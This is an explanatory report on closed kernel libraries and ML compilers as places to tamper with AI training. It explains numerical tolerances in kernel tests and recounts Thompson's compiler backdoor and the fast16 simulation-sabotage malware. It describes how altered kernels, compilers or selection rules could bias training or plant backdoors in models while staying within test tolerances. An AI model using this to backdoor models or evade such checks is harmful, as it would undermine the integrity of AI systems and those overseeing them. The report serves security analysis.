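# Closed kernel libraries and machine learning compilers as places to tamper with AI training

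## What software lies between a training script and the chip?

Kernel libraries and machine learning compilers supply the programs that carry out the arithmetic of artificial intelligence on accelerator chips. Engineers write training scripts in Python, which the chip cannot run, so each calculation has to be done by a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Some kernels come ready-made in libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, both from the chip maker NVIDIA. Compilers such as XLA and Triton generate others for the job at hand. NVIDIA does not publish the source code of cuBLAS, the core of cuDNN, or the tool that produces the final machine code for its chips, so most people who train models on those chips trust part of the arithmetic without seeing the source code behind it.

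Someone who altered a kernel or a compiler might be able to bias a model's training, or plant a chosen behaviour in the model, without changing the training script or data. Whether this would work, and whether anyone would notice, depends partly on where in the software the change is and who can access that code.

### One training step

A neural network is a long chain of calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats the same step, many thousands of times in a large run, and changes the weights slightly each time. In each step, the forward pass computes the network's outputs for a batch of examples. A loss function then measures the gap between those outputs and the desired ones as a single number, the loss. The backward pass computes the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how each weight should change to reduce the loss. Finally, the weight update moves each weight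 a small distance in that direction.

Most of the work in a step is matrix multiplication. A typical layer computes

Y = XW

where X holds the layer's inputs, one row per example, W holds its weights, and Y holds its outputs. In the backward pass the layer receives a matrix G from the layers above it. G has the same shape as Y and gives the effect of each entry of Y on the loss. The layer then needs two more multiplications:

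dW = XᵀG  and  dX = GWᵀ

(The raised T swaps rows and columns.) The matrix dW is the gradient for this layer's weights. The matrix dX goes to the layer below and serves as that layer's G. In the simplest kind of training, the new weights are W − η·dW, where the learning rate η is a small number that the engineer sets.

For example, let X be the row (1, 2) and W the column (3, 4), so that Y = 1×3 + 2×4 = 11. Suppose the correct output is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, which gives 0.5. Then G is 1, dW is (1, 2) and dX is (3, 4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (2.9, 3.8), the output falls to 10.5 and the loss falls to 0.125. If a faulty kernel had returned (1, 1.9) for dW, the loss in that step would still have been 0.5, because the loss is computed before dW. The weights would have been slightly different, and the next output would still have improved, to 10.52.

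The three multiplications are separate calls and may use separate kernels. NVIDIA's notes for the *v1.22.1 release* of the cuDNN front end list a dedicated weight-gradient kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. An error in such a kernel directly affects the weights but doesn't change that step's outputs. An error in dX spreads to every layer below. A finished model in ordinary use computes neither dW nor dX, so tests that only run finished models never exercise the kernels that compute them.

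### From Y = XW to machine code

The multiplication is one short line in the script. The framework, usually PyTorch or JAX, works out which operations the backward pass will need and sends each operation towards the chip in one of two ways.

The shorter way is to call a kernel library. On an NVIDIA chip, cuBLAS supplies matrix multiplications, and NVIDIA describes cuDNN as a library of tuned routines for the forward and backward passes of convolution, attention, normalization and matrix multiplication. The caller names the operation and the library picks the method. Yang, Deng and colleagues point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) that this leaves the exact arithmetic to the library, including the order in which a kernel adds numbers, which affects the last digits of the result.

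The longer way goes through a graph compiler, such as XLA (usually used with JAX) or PyTorch's torch.compile. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides such a compiler into two halves. The front end turns the model into a graph of operations and simplifies it, for instance by fusing a multiplication and the addition after it into one kernel. The back end fits each kernel to a particular chip and generates code. For NVIDIA chips, torch.compile writes many of its kernels in Triton, a language in which the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of numbers and the compiler assigns the work to individual threads. Even with torch.compile, the closed library may still be used. Yang and colleagues note that when PyTorch runs in its deterministic mode with its full search on, it chooses the vendor's matrix multiplication over a generated one.

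Programmers can also write kernels by hand in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++, and compile them with NVCC. NVIDIA's *NVCC* documentation describes a collection of tools run through one command, including a compiler, a linker and assemblers. NVCC separates the code for the GPU (the accelerator chip) from the code for the ordinary processor, and compiles the GPU code into PTX, a readable assembly language. Triton's own compiler also generates PTX.

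NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes PTX as the instruction set of an imaginary processor. Another program, ptxas, translates it into instructions that real chips can run. NVIDIA calls ptxas an assembler but says it behaves more like a compiler, because PTX is more abstract than any real chip's instructions. The output of ptxas is a binary file of machine code for one family of chips.

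The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip, contains a second compiler for PTX. A single application file can contain both machine code and PTX. NVIDIA's example has machine code for three older types of chip and PTX for anything newer. The older chips run the machine code as shipped. For a newer chip, the driver compiles the PTX when the application starts or first uses the code. The resulting machine code did not exist when the developer released the application, and a driver update can change it.

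| Layer | Job | Source code | Who ships it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, JAX | Run the script and derive the backward pass | Open | PyTorch project; Google |
| torch.compile, XLA | Fuse and rearrange operations, generate kernels | Open, except XLA's back end for Google's TPU chips | PyTorch project; OpenXLA project |
| Triton | Turn block-level code into assembly language | Open | Triton project (OpenAI and other contributors) |
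| cuBLAS | Ready-made matrix kernels and the rule that picks one | Closed | NVIDIA |
| cuDNN | Ready-made and generated kernels, and the rule that picks one | Core closed; front end and some kernels open | NVIDIA |
| NVCC | Turn CUDA C++ into PTX | Closed | NVIDIA |
| ptxas | Turn PTX into machine code | Closed | NVIDIA |
| PTX compiler in the driver | Turn PTX into machine code at run time | Closed | NVIDIA |
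| ROCm | AMD's libraries, compiler and runtime | Mostly open; chip firmware closed | AMD |
| libtpu | Compiler and runtime for TPUs | Closed | Google |
| CANN | Huawei's libraries, compiler and runtime | Libraries open; compiler opened in part | Huawei |

### How much the vendors have opened

NVIDIA has published a good deal of material since late 2025, most of it near the top of the stack. NVIDIA's *cuDNN Frontend* is open source and includes a growing set of kernels that anyone may read and modify, several of them for the backward pass, but it still needs the cuDNN library underneath. The company has also opened parts of CUDA Tile, a newer system for kernels that work on blocks of numbers. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) describes the system's intermediate language, Tile IR, as a second route to the chip alongside PTX, and the company is working on a version of Triton that would use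 it. The public repository, NVIDIA's *CUDA Tile IR*, holds the language definition, its file format and a test suite. Readers can now follow a kernel further down the stack than before, but not through the final translation to machine code, which is done by the driver or by tileiras, a tool in NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit.

AMD, by contrast, calls its ROCm stack "composed primarily of open-source software", and with *ROCm 10.0*, released in August 2026, the build and release system is open as well. AMD describes ROCm as one open source tree that includes its matrix library, rocBLAS. Yang and colleagues list rocBLAS as closed, but AMD's account is the better guide here. According to Wikipedia's *ROCm* article, the firmware, which runs inside the GPU's own controllers, is not open.

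Much of the software above Google's TPU chips is public. The latest addition is TorchTPU, an open-source link between PyTorch and TPUs. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) presents it as a joint project of Google and Meta. The XLA compiler is also open, but its TPU back end is not. When Artemev (2022), in *Compiling Tensorflow/JAX with custom XLA optimisation passes on TPU*, asked XLA's developers how to add a compiler pass for TPUs, Peter Hawkins replied that the TPU compiler was a "closed-source black box", although most of its early stages were the same as in open XLA. That answer is old, but in 2026 libtpu, the library that contains this compiler, still came as prebuilt files of 130 megabytes, according to CERN's mirror of the Python package index.

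Huawei announced in March 2026 that it had "fully open-sourced" CANN, the software for its Ascend chips. The press release (Huawei, 2026) lists components from operator libraries to programming languages, but does not mention the compiler. This matches Huawei's August 2025 plan to open only the interfaces of the compiler and the virtual instruction set, and to open the source of everything else. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* reports that the company has since gone further and released the intermediate language on which its BiSheng compiler is built. An intermediate language is a large part of a compiler, but it does not emit the machine code, so "fully" is probably too strong.

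### The kernel, the compiler and the selection rule

An attacker who wants to change the result of Y = XW has three different things to aim at.

The most obvious place to tamper is the kernel itself. An altered multiplication kernel in cuBLAS would affect every program that calls it and no others. The change would be in a file on disk, which someone could in principle compare with a good copy.

Altering the compiler can affect more kernels than altering a library. The compiler can change kernels as it translates them, leaving their source clean, and may do so only when it recognises a certain pattern in the code. Libraries and compilers also overlap, since cuDNN generates some of its fused kernels while the program runs, and these may never be saved as files that anyone could compare.

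The third target, the rule that picks one kernel among many, gets less attention. A library holds many kernels for the same operation because the fastest one depends on the size of the matrices and on the chip. cuBLAS chooses with a closed cost model, and cuDNN uses built-in heuristics. Triton's autotuner times a list of candidates and stores the fastest. Each candidate may be correct within the usual rounding, but the last digits of their results do not all match. Whoever controls the rule can therefore change the arithmetic without editing any kernel, or send a few unusual cases to a bad kernel.

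A fault in cuBLAS shows how quietly the last of these can happen. Yang and colleagues compared cuBLAS with their own reconstruction of it on 110,813 randomly chosen matrix sizes. On 60 of them, all involving very long sums, cuBLAS left off the end of the sum. Nothing suggests that anyone put the fault there on purpose. They also queried the cost model 8.25 million times to map its choices for matrix-vector products, and seven of the answers appeared only at extreme sizes. A selection rule can therefore have branches that normal work seldom or never reaches. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, completely replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library in its DeepSeek-V4 training software. It did this for reproducibility, because cuBLAS's choice of kernel changed the arithmetic with the batch size. Custom kernels still need NVIDIA's assembler or driver to turn them into machine code for an NVIDIA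 chip.

Any of the three alterations could act all the time or only occasionally. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. In machine learning, the word usually refers to behaviour in the model. Chen and colleagues describe backdoored models as ones that behave normally on ordinary inputs but misclassify inputs containing the trigger. Attackers plant such behaviour by poisoning the training data, interfering with the training process or supplying a malicious model design. Tampered software could contain its own backdoor, such as a kernel that miscalculates only for one matrix size. It could also be used to train a backdoor into a model, but this is much harder because the error would have to make the model learn something specific.

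### Who could make the change

The vendor can reach all three targets. "The vendor" here includes a single engineer with the right permissions, or an intruder who has stolen them. The altered file would arrive as a normal update, and for the closed parts, customers have no source code to compare it with. Updates can also be small. Since 9 March 2026, NVIDIA has offered cuBLAS patches separately from CUDA Toolkit releases.

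A state with legal power over the vendor could order it to make the change, and would then have the same reach. That state is primarily the United States for NVIDIA, AMD and Google, and China for Huawei. But several engineers would have to know about the change and keep quiet. Because a vendor sends the same files to nearly everyone, the change would also affect friendly users unless it had a narrow trigger or went only to selected customers.

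Package distributors stand between the vendor and the cluster. NVIDIA offers cuDNN through pip and conda, two package managers for Python users, and inside ready-made Docker images, and many institutions keep mirrors of these collections. A dishonest distributor could rebuild an open component such as Triton with a small change in it. Tampering with a closed library takes more skill, because the distributor would have to edit machine code or put a substitute in front of the real file. Digital fingerprints can help users detect files altered by a mirror. The package index lists one for every file of the cuDNN front end, and users can check that a download matches it, though a match doesn't show how the uploader built the file. AMD is moving its GPU packages, driver and tools to a single repository, which it advertises as "one host to trust", but this also means an attacker would need to compromise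 only one host to target all of them.

An insider who builds the cluster's software image, the bundle of software that every machine in the cluster starts from, has the smallest reach and perhaps the easiest job. The builder picks the versions, can replace any file, and controls the settings that decide which copy of a library a program loads when the machine holds several. In ROCm 10.0, AMD changed its installed packages so that they look first for the libraries AMD tested them with. Its downloadable archives still let the machine's own settings take precedence, because some customers rely on that. The change guards against version mix-ups but would not stop someone who can overwrite the files. This insider could also tamper with the rule that selects which kernel runs. ROCm 10.0 includes a tool that lets customers measure AMD's matrix kernels on their own workloads and save a profile that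 favours the fastest ones. Because the profile is data, a reviewer who reads only code could miss a bad one.

### Why readable source does not settle what runs

Even when code is open source, the cluster runs files that other software built from it, and most users install those files prebuilt. For instance, version 1.25.0 of NVIDIA's open cuDNN front end is on the Python package index only as prebuilt files, and its source is in a separate public repository. A reader who studies the repository and then installs the package is assuming that the package was built from that source.

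Even when readers compile the source themselves, the output depends on the compiler, its version and its settings. Yang and colleagues stress that one kernel source, compiled twice by the same compiler with different tuning parameters, may or may not give the same bits, and a Triton matrix multiplication can have thousands of permitted parameter settings. The autotuner chooses among them by timing them on the machine where the job runs. The compiler's output then goes to ptxas or the driver. Yang and colleagues count the assembly language, PTX on NVIDIA's chips, as the lowest readable level, but the vendor's assembler below it may still rearrange a sum when it treats the change as safe.

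Two clusters can run the same script from the same public source and execute different machine code even if nobody has tampered with either. One may have a newer chip, a different driver version, or an autotuner that chose a different candidate. Such a difference is therefore not proof of tampering. Rebuilding the open layers from source can reduce doubt about them, but outsiders do not have the source for cuBLAS, ptxas or libtpu, so they have to judge those by the numerical results.

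## How much numerical error do engineers accept?

Two correct kernels for the same operation often return slightly different numbers. Chips store numbers with limited digits and round after most calculations, and the two kernels may round in different places. So when engineers compare a kernel's output with a reference computation, an independent calculation of the same result, they usually don't demand an exact match. They set a tolerance, the largest difference the test accepts. Someone who tampered with a kernel would have to keep its errors within that tolerance to pass the test.

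### Digits and rounding steps

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2, with a sign, some significant digits and an exponent that moves the point. FP32 uses 32 bits. BF16 uses 16 and covers almost the same range, but without most of the digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but has more digits and a much smaller range than BF16. FP8 comes in two variants, E4M3 and E5M2, named after the number of bits they use for the exponent and for the digits. The significant bits and largest values below come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), and the other columns follow from them.

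| Format | Significant bits | Decimal digits (roughly) | Rounding step between 1 and 2 | Largest number | Nearest value to π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 7 | 0.00000012 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1415927 |
| FP16 | 11 | 3 | 0.00098 | 65,504 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 8 | 2 | 0.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 57,344 | 3 |

The rounding step, which programmers call a unit in the last place (ULP), is the gap between one number in the format and the next. It doubles at every power of two, so neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart just above 1 and 2 apart just above 256. Rounding to the nearest number gives an error of at most half a step. That error is at most 0.4% of the number in BF16 and about 6 parts in 100 million in FP32.

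### A sum that depends on its order

Take the numbers 256, 1 and 1 in BF16. The sum 256 + 1 is 257, which lies halfway between the BF16 numbers 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties gives 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. But if the kernel adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258. So

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

In FP32 both orders give 258, but the order of addition can still change the less significant digits of a sum. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation* gives an example with three FP32 numbers close to 2, 1 and 8, where the two orders give results one rounding step apart, about a millionth. Adding the small numbers first gives the worse answer there, so no simple rule picks the best order. Every operation in the example follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

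Subtraction can turn a small rounding error into a large one. In BF16, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while 1 + (256 − 256) gives 1. The first answer is off by 100%, although the only rounding error, from rounding 257 to 256, was less than half a percent.

### Where correct kernels differ

Each entry of Y = XW is a sum of products, often thousands, which a kernel has to add in some order. There are more than 34 million ways to add even ten numbers, counting only those that pair the numbers differently. Chips do many additions at once, so kernels split the work among threads and then combine the partial sums. As Yang and colleagues explain, the result depends on how many numbers each thread adds and how many threads there are, but not on when the data is loaded. cuBLAS may also cut a long sum into pieces, add up each piece separately and combine the totals.

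Matrix hardware also introduces numerical differences. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, add a whole group of products in one operation. They line the products up with the largest one and drop any bits that fall outside a fixed width. Khattak and Mikaitis worked out these widths by feeding the chips carefully chosen inputs. For FP8, the H100 keeps 13 bits after the binary point and the newer B200 keeps 25. Suppose one product is 1 and the other 31 in the group are each 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. The H100 drops all 31 small products and returns 1, while the B200 returns about 1.0019. The result also depends on the instruction used, because the H100 has a second FP8 instruction that converts the inputs to FP16 and adds the products at the greater width. On the older V100, they found that 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 × 2.25 can lead to different totals when the same tiny products are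 added to each.

NVIDIA's public PTX manual leaves the order of accumulation and the rounding in tensor cores "unspecified", as Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*. They also corrected earlier researchers, who had thought that tensor cores round towards zero. Rounding towards zero would turn 1 minus a tiny amount into the next representable number below 1, but a tensor core can drop the tiny amount before subtracting and return 1.

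Frameworks sometimes allow less precision than the format's name suggests. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), the framework by default lets some GPUs shorten partial sums to BF16. It also lets FP32 convolutions on recent NVIDIA chips use TF32, a faster mode that reads only the first 10 bits after the leading digit.

Compilers can merge a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. NVIDIA gives the example of computing x² − 1 for x = 1.0008 with five significant digits. The fused version gives 0.0016006, while rounding x² first gives 0.0016; the exact answer is 0.00160064. NVIDIA's CUDA compiler, NVCC, merges the two operations by default.

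Square roots, which normalization needs, are fairly easy to round correctly. Exponentials, which attention needs, are harder, because for rare inputs even a very accurate calculation leaves the last digit in doubt, and most libraries accept a small error. NVIDIA chips also have fast units that only approximate exponentials and one divided by a square root. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these units were off by up to two rounding steps, and that the same input always produced the same error. NVIDIA publishes maximum errors for its mathematical functions, but they are based on "extensive but not exhaustive tests" and are not guaranteed, according to its programming guide as quoted in Intel's *CUDA vs OpenCL math builtin precision*.

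### Random results and repeatable ones

All the differences described so far can be exactly repeatable, but atomic additions can make two runs on the same machine give different bits. Many threads add their partial sums directly to one place in memory in the order they arrive, and that order depends on factors such as memory delays and the temperature of the chip.

This randomness matters more in training than in ordinary use of a model, because much of it is in the backward pass. NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends*, a page of the cuDNN documentation, lists routines whose atomic additions cause "truly random" rounding errors, and several of them compute gradients for convolutions. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) describes four implementations of attention. All have repeatable forward passes, but the three faster ones have random backward passes by default. Engineers can switch two of these to a repeatable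 version. DeepSeek removed the atomic additions from its own backward pass by giving each processor on the chip a separate buffer and summing the buffers in a fixed order.

Without atomic additions, a result usually depends only on the configuration. Cankaya ran language models on rented NVIDIA GPUs, keeping the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips fixed. Repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different physical cards of the same GPU model. The only exceptions came from kernels for some language models with compressed integer weights, and Cankaya traced these to atomic additions. The contents of the other inputs in the batch never affected the bits, but changing the batch size often did, because the library chose a different kernel for the new shape.

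NVIDIA's guarantees have similar conditions. In its manual *cuBLAS* (2026), NVIDIA promises that the library will produce the same bits on every run with the same toolkit version, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processors. The promise does not hold in some cases, such as when several streams of work run at once. For its cuDNN library, NVIDIA does not promise identical bits across architectures.

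PyTorch has an optional setting that times several cuDNN convolution algorithms at the start of a job and keeps the fastest. Because timings vary slightly, it may choose a different algorithm the next day on the same machine. Results can then differ between runs even if each algorithm is repeatable, and an engineer who doesn't record which one ran can't tell the difference from random noise.

CUB, one of NVIDIA's open CUDA libraries, now lets programmers choose how repeatable a sum should be. The loosest setting allows atomic additions. The default adds in a fixed order and gives the same bits on every run on the same GPU. The strictest sorts the numbers into a fixed set of size ranges before adding them, which gives the same bits on different GPUs but takes 20% to 30% longer on large sums. That slowdown helps explain why engineers often accept differences in the results.

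These differences can become sizable by the end of a model. Cankaya measured a model's internal values diverging by 1% to 5% after major library updates. Yang and colleagues cite a test of a 7-billion-parameter model in BF16 in which accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation.

### The tolerances in PyTorch's tests

The standard comparison function, in PyTorch's *torch.testing*, accepts an entry when

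|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

Here rtol is the relative tolerance, which grows with the expected value, and atol is the absolute tolerance, a fixed allowance that keeps the test from being impossibly strict near zero. The function applies the rule to every entry separately. If the programmer sets no values, it uses these:

| Format | rtol | atol | rtol in rounding steps, for a value of 1 |
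|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 10.9 |
| FP16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 1.0 |
| BF16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 2.0 |

For BF16, this means that if the right answer is 1.5, the test accepts seven values: 1.5 and the three nearest BF16 values on each side. A 4,096 × 4,096 output matrix has nearly 17 million entries, each with a similar margin. PyTorch's list doesn't include FP8, and unlisted formats get zero tolerance, so engineers who test FP8 kernels have to set their own limits or accept only exact matches.

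The absolute tolerance makes the FP32 test much less strict for small numbers than it looks. It is the larger part of the allowance for every value below about 7.7. If the expected value is 0.000005, the kernel passes if it returns zero or even −0.000005. Both results would also pass in FP16 and BF16. Gradients can contain many values this small, and the default test would not detect a wrong sign in them.

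The source of these numbers isn't obvious. drisspg (2025), a programmer who blogs about PyTorch, compared them with the largest error that a single rounding can cause, which is half a step. The relative tolerance was 2 times that error for FP16, 4.1 times for BF16, 21.8 times for FP32 and about 900 million times for FP64. drisspg looked for a derivation and found nothing better than "vibes". But a comment in PyTorch's source code points to an analysis of logged test results, so the developers probably looked at how much results differed in practice. That is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it doesn't measure how much error a training run can withstand.

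PyTorch describes its default tolerances as strict and encourages users to adapt them. Users may have to do so for long sums, where the expected errors can exceed the defaults.

### Worst cases and typical errors

Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. Each addition then returns the exact sum of its two inputs multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is somewhere between −u and u. If a kernel adds n products p₁ to pₙ one after another, the first product goes through n − 1 of these roundings. Adding up the worst that can happen to every product gives, to a close approximation,

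|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) × u × (|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |pₙ|)

A kernel that adds the products in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, can replace the factor n − 1 in the error bound with the number of rounds. For 4,096 products, the factor is then 12 instead of 4,095.

Suppose the 4,096 products are each about 1 in size, with random signs, and the kernel adds them one by one in FP32. Their sizes add up to about 4,096, and the formula gives a maximum error of about 1. The sum itself is typically around 64, because most of the positive and negative products cancel. The typical error is about 0.00007, more than 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

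There are two reasons for the gap. First, in practice about half the roundings go up and half go down, so most of the error cancels, whereas the maximum assumes they all go the same way. If 4,096 errors of equal size have random directions, their total is usually around 64 times the size of one, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. Second, the formula assumes that the running total is as large as the sum of the absolute values of the numbers being added. When those numbers have mixed signs, the running total stays far smaller, so each rounding error is smaller too.

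A tolerance set at the theoretical maximum error would never reject a sound kernel, but it would also accept errors thousands of times larger than normal. PyTorch's default tolerance for FP32 is too strict. For a result of 64, it allows an error of about 0.00009, barely more than the typical error, and it allows less for results closer to zero. A sound kernel would fail on some entries of a large matrix, so an engineer would have to loosen the test.

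Tests of BF16 kernels leave much more room for error. These kernels usually keep the running total in FP32 and round to BF16 at the end. For a result near 64, the FP32 additions contribute an error of only about 0.00007 and the final rounding adds up to 0.25, while the default test allows about 1. An altered kernel could therefore make errors in the sum thousands of times larger than those from normal FP32 addition and still pass.

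The cancelling also depends on the errors being independent of each other. If a kernel adds 4,096 ones in BF16 and keeps the total in BF16 too, the total stops at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 every time. Each sum is correctly rounded to the nearest number, but every error after that point is in the same direction.

### Size and direction

An error is unbiased if it averages to zero over many calculations, and biased if it tends to go in one direction. Ordinary rounding to the nearest number is close to unbiased on varied data. Cutting off digits is biased because it tends to move numbers toward zero.

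Some commercial chips have biased errors by design. According to PyTorch's documentation, AMD's MI300 rounds down when it adds in TF32, so its results are slightly too low on average. Khattak and Mikaitis measured NVIDIA's tensor cores and found that they cut off the extra digits in TF32. Their measurements are better evidence than PyTorch's documentation, which describes NVIDIA's TF32 as rounding to nearest. Rounding down lowers both positive and negative numbers, while cutting off digits mostly pulls them towards zero. In a matrix with as many positive as negative entries, the errors from cutting off digits can average out to zero even though nearly every entry shrinks, so whether the error looks biased can depend on which entries the engineer averages over.

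Another AMD chip, the MI200, replaces extremely small FP16 numbers with zero in its matrix instructions. These numbers are most common in gradients, and PyTorch warns that some models may fail to train properly as a result. PyTorch therefore uses a different method for the backward pass on that chip by default.

PyTorch's standard test limits the size of each error but not its direction, so it does not distinguish a biased kernel from an unbiased one when both stay within the limit. For a BF16 entry that should be 1, the test allows an error of 0.016. Across 10,000 such entries, one kernel might return values that are 0.0078 too high or too low at random, while another always returns values 0.0078 too high. Both would pass, but the first kernel's errors would add up to about 0.8 in one direction or the other, and the second's would add up to 78.

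## Has anyone tampered with a compiler or with scientific arithmetic?

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built the best-known tampered compiler. As Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, this C compiler detected two programs and changed them while compiling them. It made the Unix login program accept a password of Thompson's choosing for any user, and it put the code for both changes into each new copy of the compiler. Thompson could then delete that code from the compiler's source, because the compiled program would put it back each time. The programming notes *Trusting Trust*, by thaliaarchi, report that Thompson later confirmed carrying out the attack internally. A mistake in the backdoor made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Someone noticed and rebuilt the compiler from assembly language, which removed the backdoor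 by accident. Reading the source cannot reveal such a change, but diverse double-compiling, a method that uses a second compiler, can. Thompson warned that the same trick would work in an assembler, and that tampering gets harder to find at lower levels. The assembler for NVIDIA's chips, ptxas, is closed source.

Thompson's compiler created a backdoor into a computer but did not change its arithmetic. Compiler viruses have also appeared outside the laboratory, including one that affected the programming tool Delphi in 2009 (jpluimers, 2016, *Ken Thompson*). But the clearest known case of tampering with scientific calculations is malware called fast16, which changed compiled programs as the computer loaded them and did not alter the compiler.

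### How fast16 chose its targets

fast16 ran on Windows computers and altered the results of physics simulations. The first public analysis, SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), came out in April 2026, but the malware's two main files carry build dates from July and August 2005. SentinelOne, a security company, suspected three engineering programs of being the targets but could not confirm any of them. Another security company then did. Symantec's *Fast16* identifies the targets as LS-DYNA, which was on SentinelOne's list, and AUTODYN, which was not. Engineers use both to simulate explosions and the behaviour of materials, and LS-DYNA is also common in car crash testing.

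fast16 did its damage through a driver that Windows loaded at startup, below the level of ordinary programs. Whenever the computer read a program file from disk, the driver looked for a label left by Intel's compiler. If it found one, it searched the machine code for certain sequences of instructions, using a table of 101 rules. When a rule matched, the driver either recorded where the program kept some value or diverted the program into code that fast16 had added. The driver changed only the copy in memory, so comparing the file on disk with the manufacturer's original on a clean machine would have shown no difference.

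SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more of the rules' patterns. Those files were tools for precise calculation in fields such as civil engineering and physics.

The rules also depended on the exact version of the program, because recompiling a program can change the machine code that a rule has to match. Symantec sorted the rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, and concluded that fast16's makers had probably followed their targets' software updates for years. An outsider who wanted to patch cuBLAS in this way would also have to keep the rules up to date with each release. NVIDIA could avoid that work by making the change in the source code.

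Even in the programs it targeted, fast16 usually left the results unchanged. In LS-DYNA, it first checked that the user had chosen one of three equations of state for high explosives. (An equation of state describes how a material's pressure changes as it is compressed or expands.) It then waited until a quantity in the simulation had reached five times its starting value. After that, it changed results only where the density had passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, uranium reaches that density only under the shock compression of an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze a uranium core. The checks in AUTODYN were similar.

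The software would therefore have simulated a car crash correctly. It would also have passed almost any test that an engineer might have run against a known answer.

### How large the errors were

fast16 lowered the pressure inside the simulated uranium. In LS-DYNA it did this by shrinking three stress values that together represent the pressure. The reduction started from nothing at 30 g/cm³ and grew in a straight line with the density. For a density ρ above 30, the altered program returned

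true value × [1 − (1 − f) × (ρ − 30) / (E − 30)]

where E is an end density and f is the fraction of the true value that would be left there. The simulation did not have to get as far as E, which only set the slope of the line. For LS-DYNA, E was 60 and f was 0.01. At a density of 33 the formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 3/30, so the program returned about 90% of the true value. Symantec lists four more settings for different versions of AUTODYN. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

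| Program | End density E (g/cm³) | Fraction left at E | Value returned at 33 g/cm³, as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 90% |
| AUTODYN | 60 | 42% | 94% |
| AUTODYN | 40 | 10% | 73% |
| AUTODYN | 47 | 10% | 84% |
| AUTODYN | 48 | 8% | 85% |

Another routine in fast16 was cruder. It ignored the first and sixteenth calls. On other calls, if an input value was between 30 and 65, it cut the output to 10% of the normal value and kept it there.

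An independent analysis supports much of this. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* appeared before anyone had confirmed the target programs, and it describes the same kind of curve. Values below a threshold passed through unchanged, values above it shrank along a straight line, and beyond a further limit the result stayed constant. Reversemode could not tell what the quantities were, but the settings in the code included 60 and 48, which match two of Symantec's end densities, and 19.0, which is close to the normal density of uranium in g/cm³. The function had settings for both single and double precision, so switching to double precision would not have avoided the tampering.

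These errors were far larger than rounding errors. One rounding in FP32, the single-precision format, is off by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, and a 10% cut is more than a million times larger. SentinelOne, writing before the targets were certain, described "small but systematic errors". According to Symantec's figures, the errors were small only just above 30 g/cm³, but they were systematic, since every one reduced the value.

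A narrow trigger kept fast16 hidden. If engineers had run a simulation that met the trigger conditions on both an infected machine and a clean one, and compared the results, they would have seen a difference larger than any reasonable tolerance.

### Whether the engineers noticed

David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, doubts that the altered graphs would have looked odd if the values were only 1% to 5% too low. He made the comment in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zetter Zero Day. Under the LS-DYNA settings, errors of that size occur at densities between about 30.3 and 31.5. The errors soon become much larger at higher densities, so it is harder to believe that nobody would have noticed anything strange.

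fast16 altered single output values but not the values that depended on them, so the pressure, for example, might no longer have matched the density. Symantec thinks the results could have looked reasonable to a layman, while an expert might have spotted the inconsistencies.

The engineers may have noticed something wrong. fast16's makers seem to have added rules for an older version of the simulation software after adding rules for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw odd results and went back to the older version, and that fast16's makers then targeted that version too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If the explanation is right, the makers must have had recent information about which version the engineers were using.

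It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded. In Zetter Zero Day's account, fast16 replaced the data before it reached the graphs, so the pressure looked too low and a working design seemed to have failed. The engineers would then have wasted time and resources trying to fix a problem that did not exist. But Reversemode found that the altered values went back to the solver, the part of the program that calculates the next moment of the simulation. And when Symantec ran tests up to a density of 33, the simulated material ended up more compressed than it should have been, which is consistent with it pushing back with too little pressure. Such an error could make a bad design look good or a good one look bad, and Symantec leaves both possibilities open.

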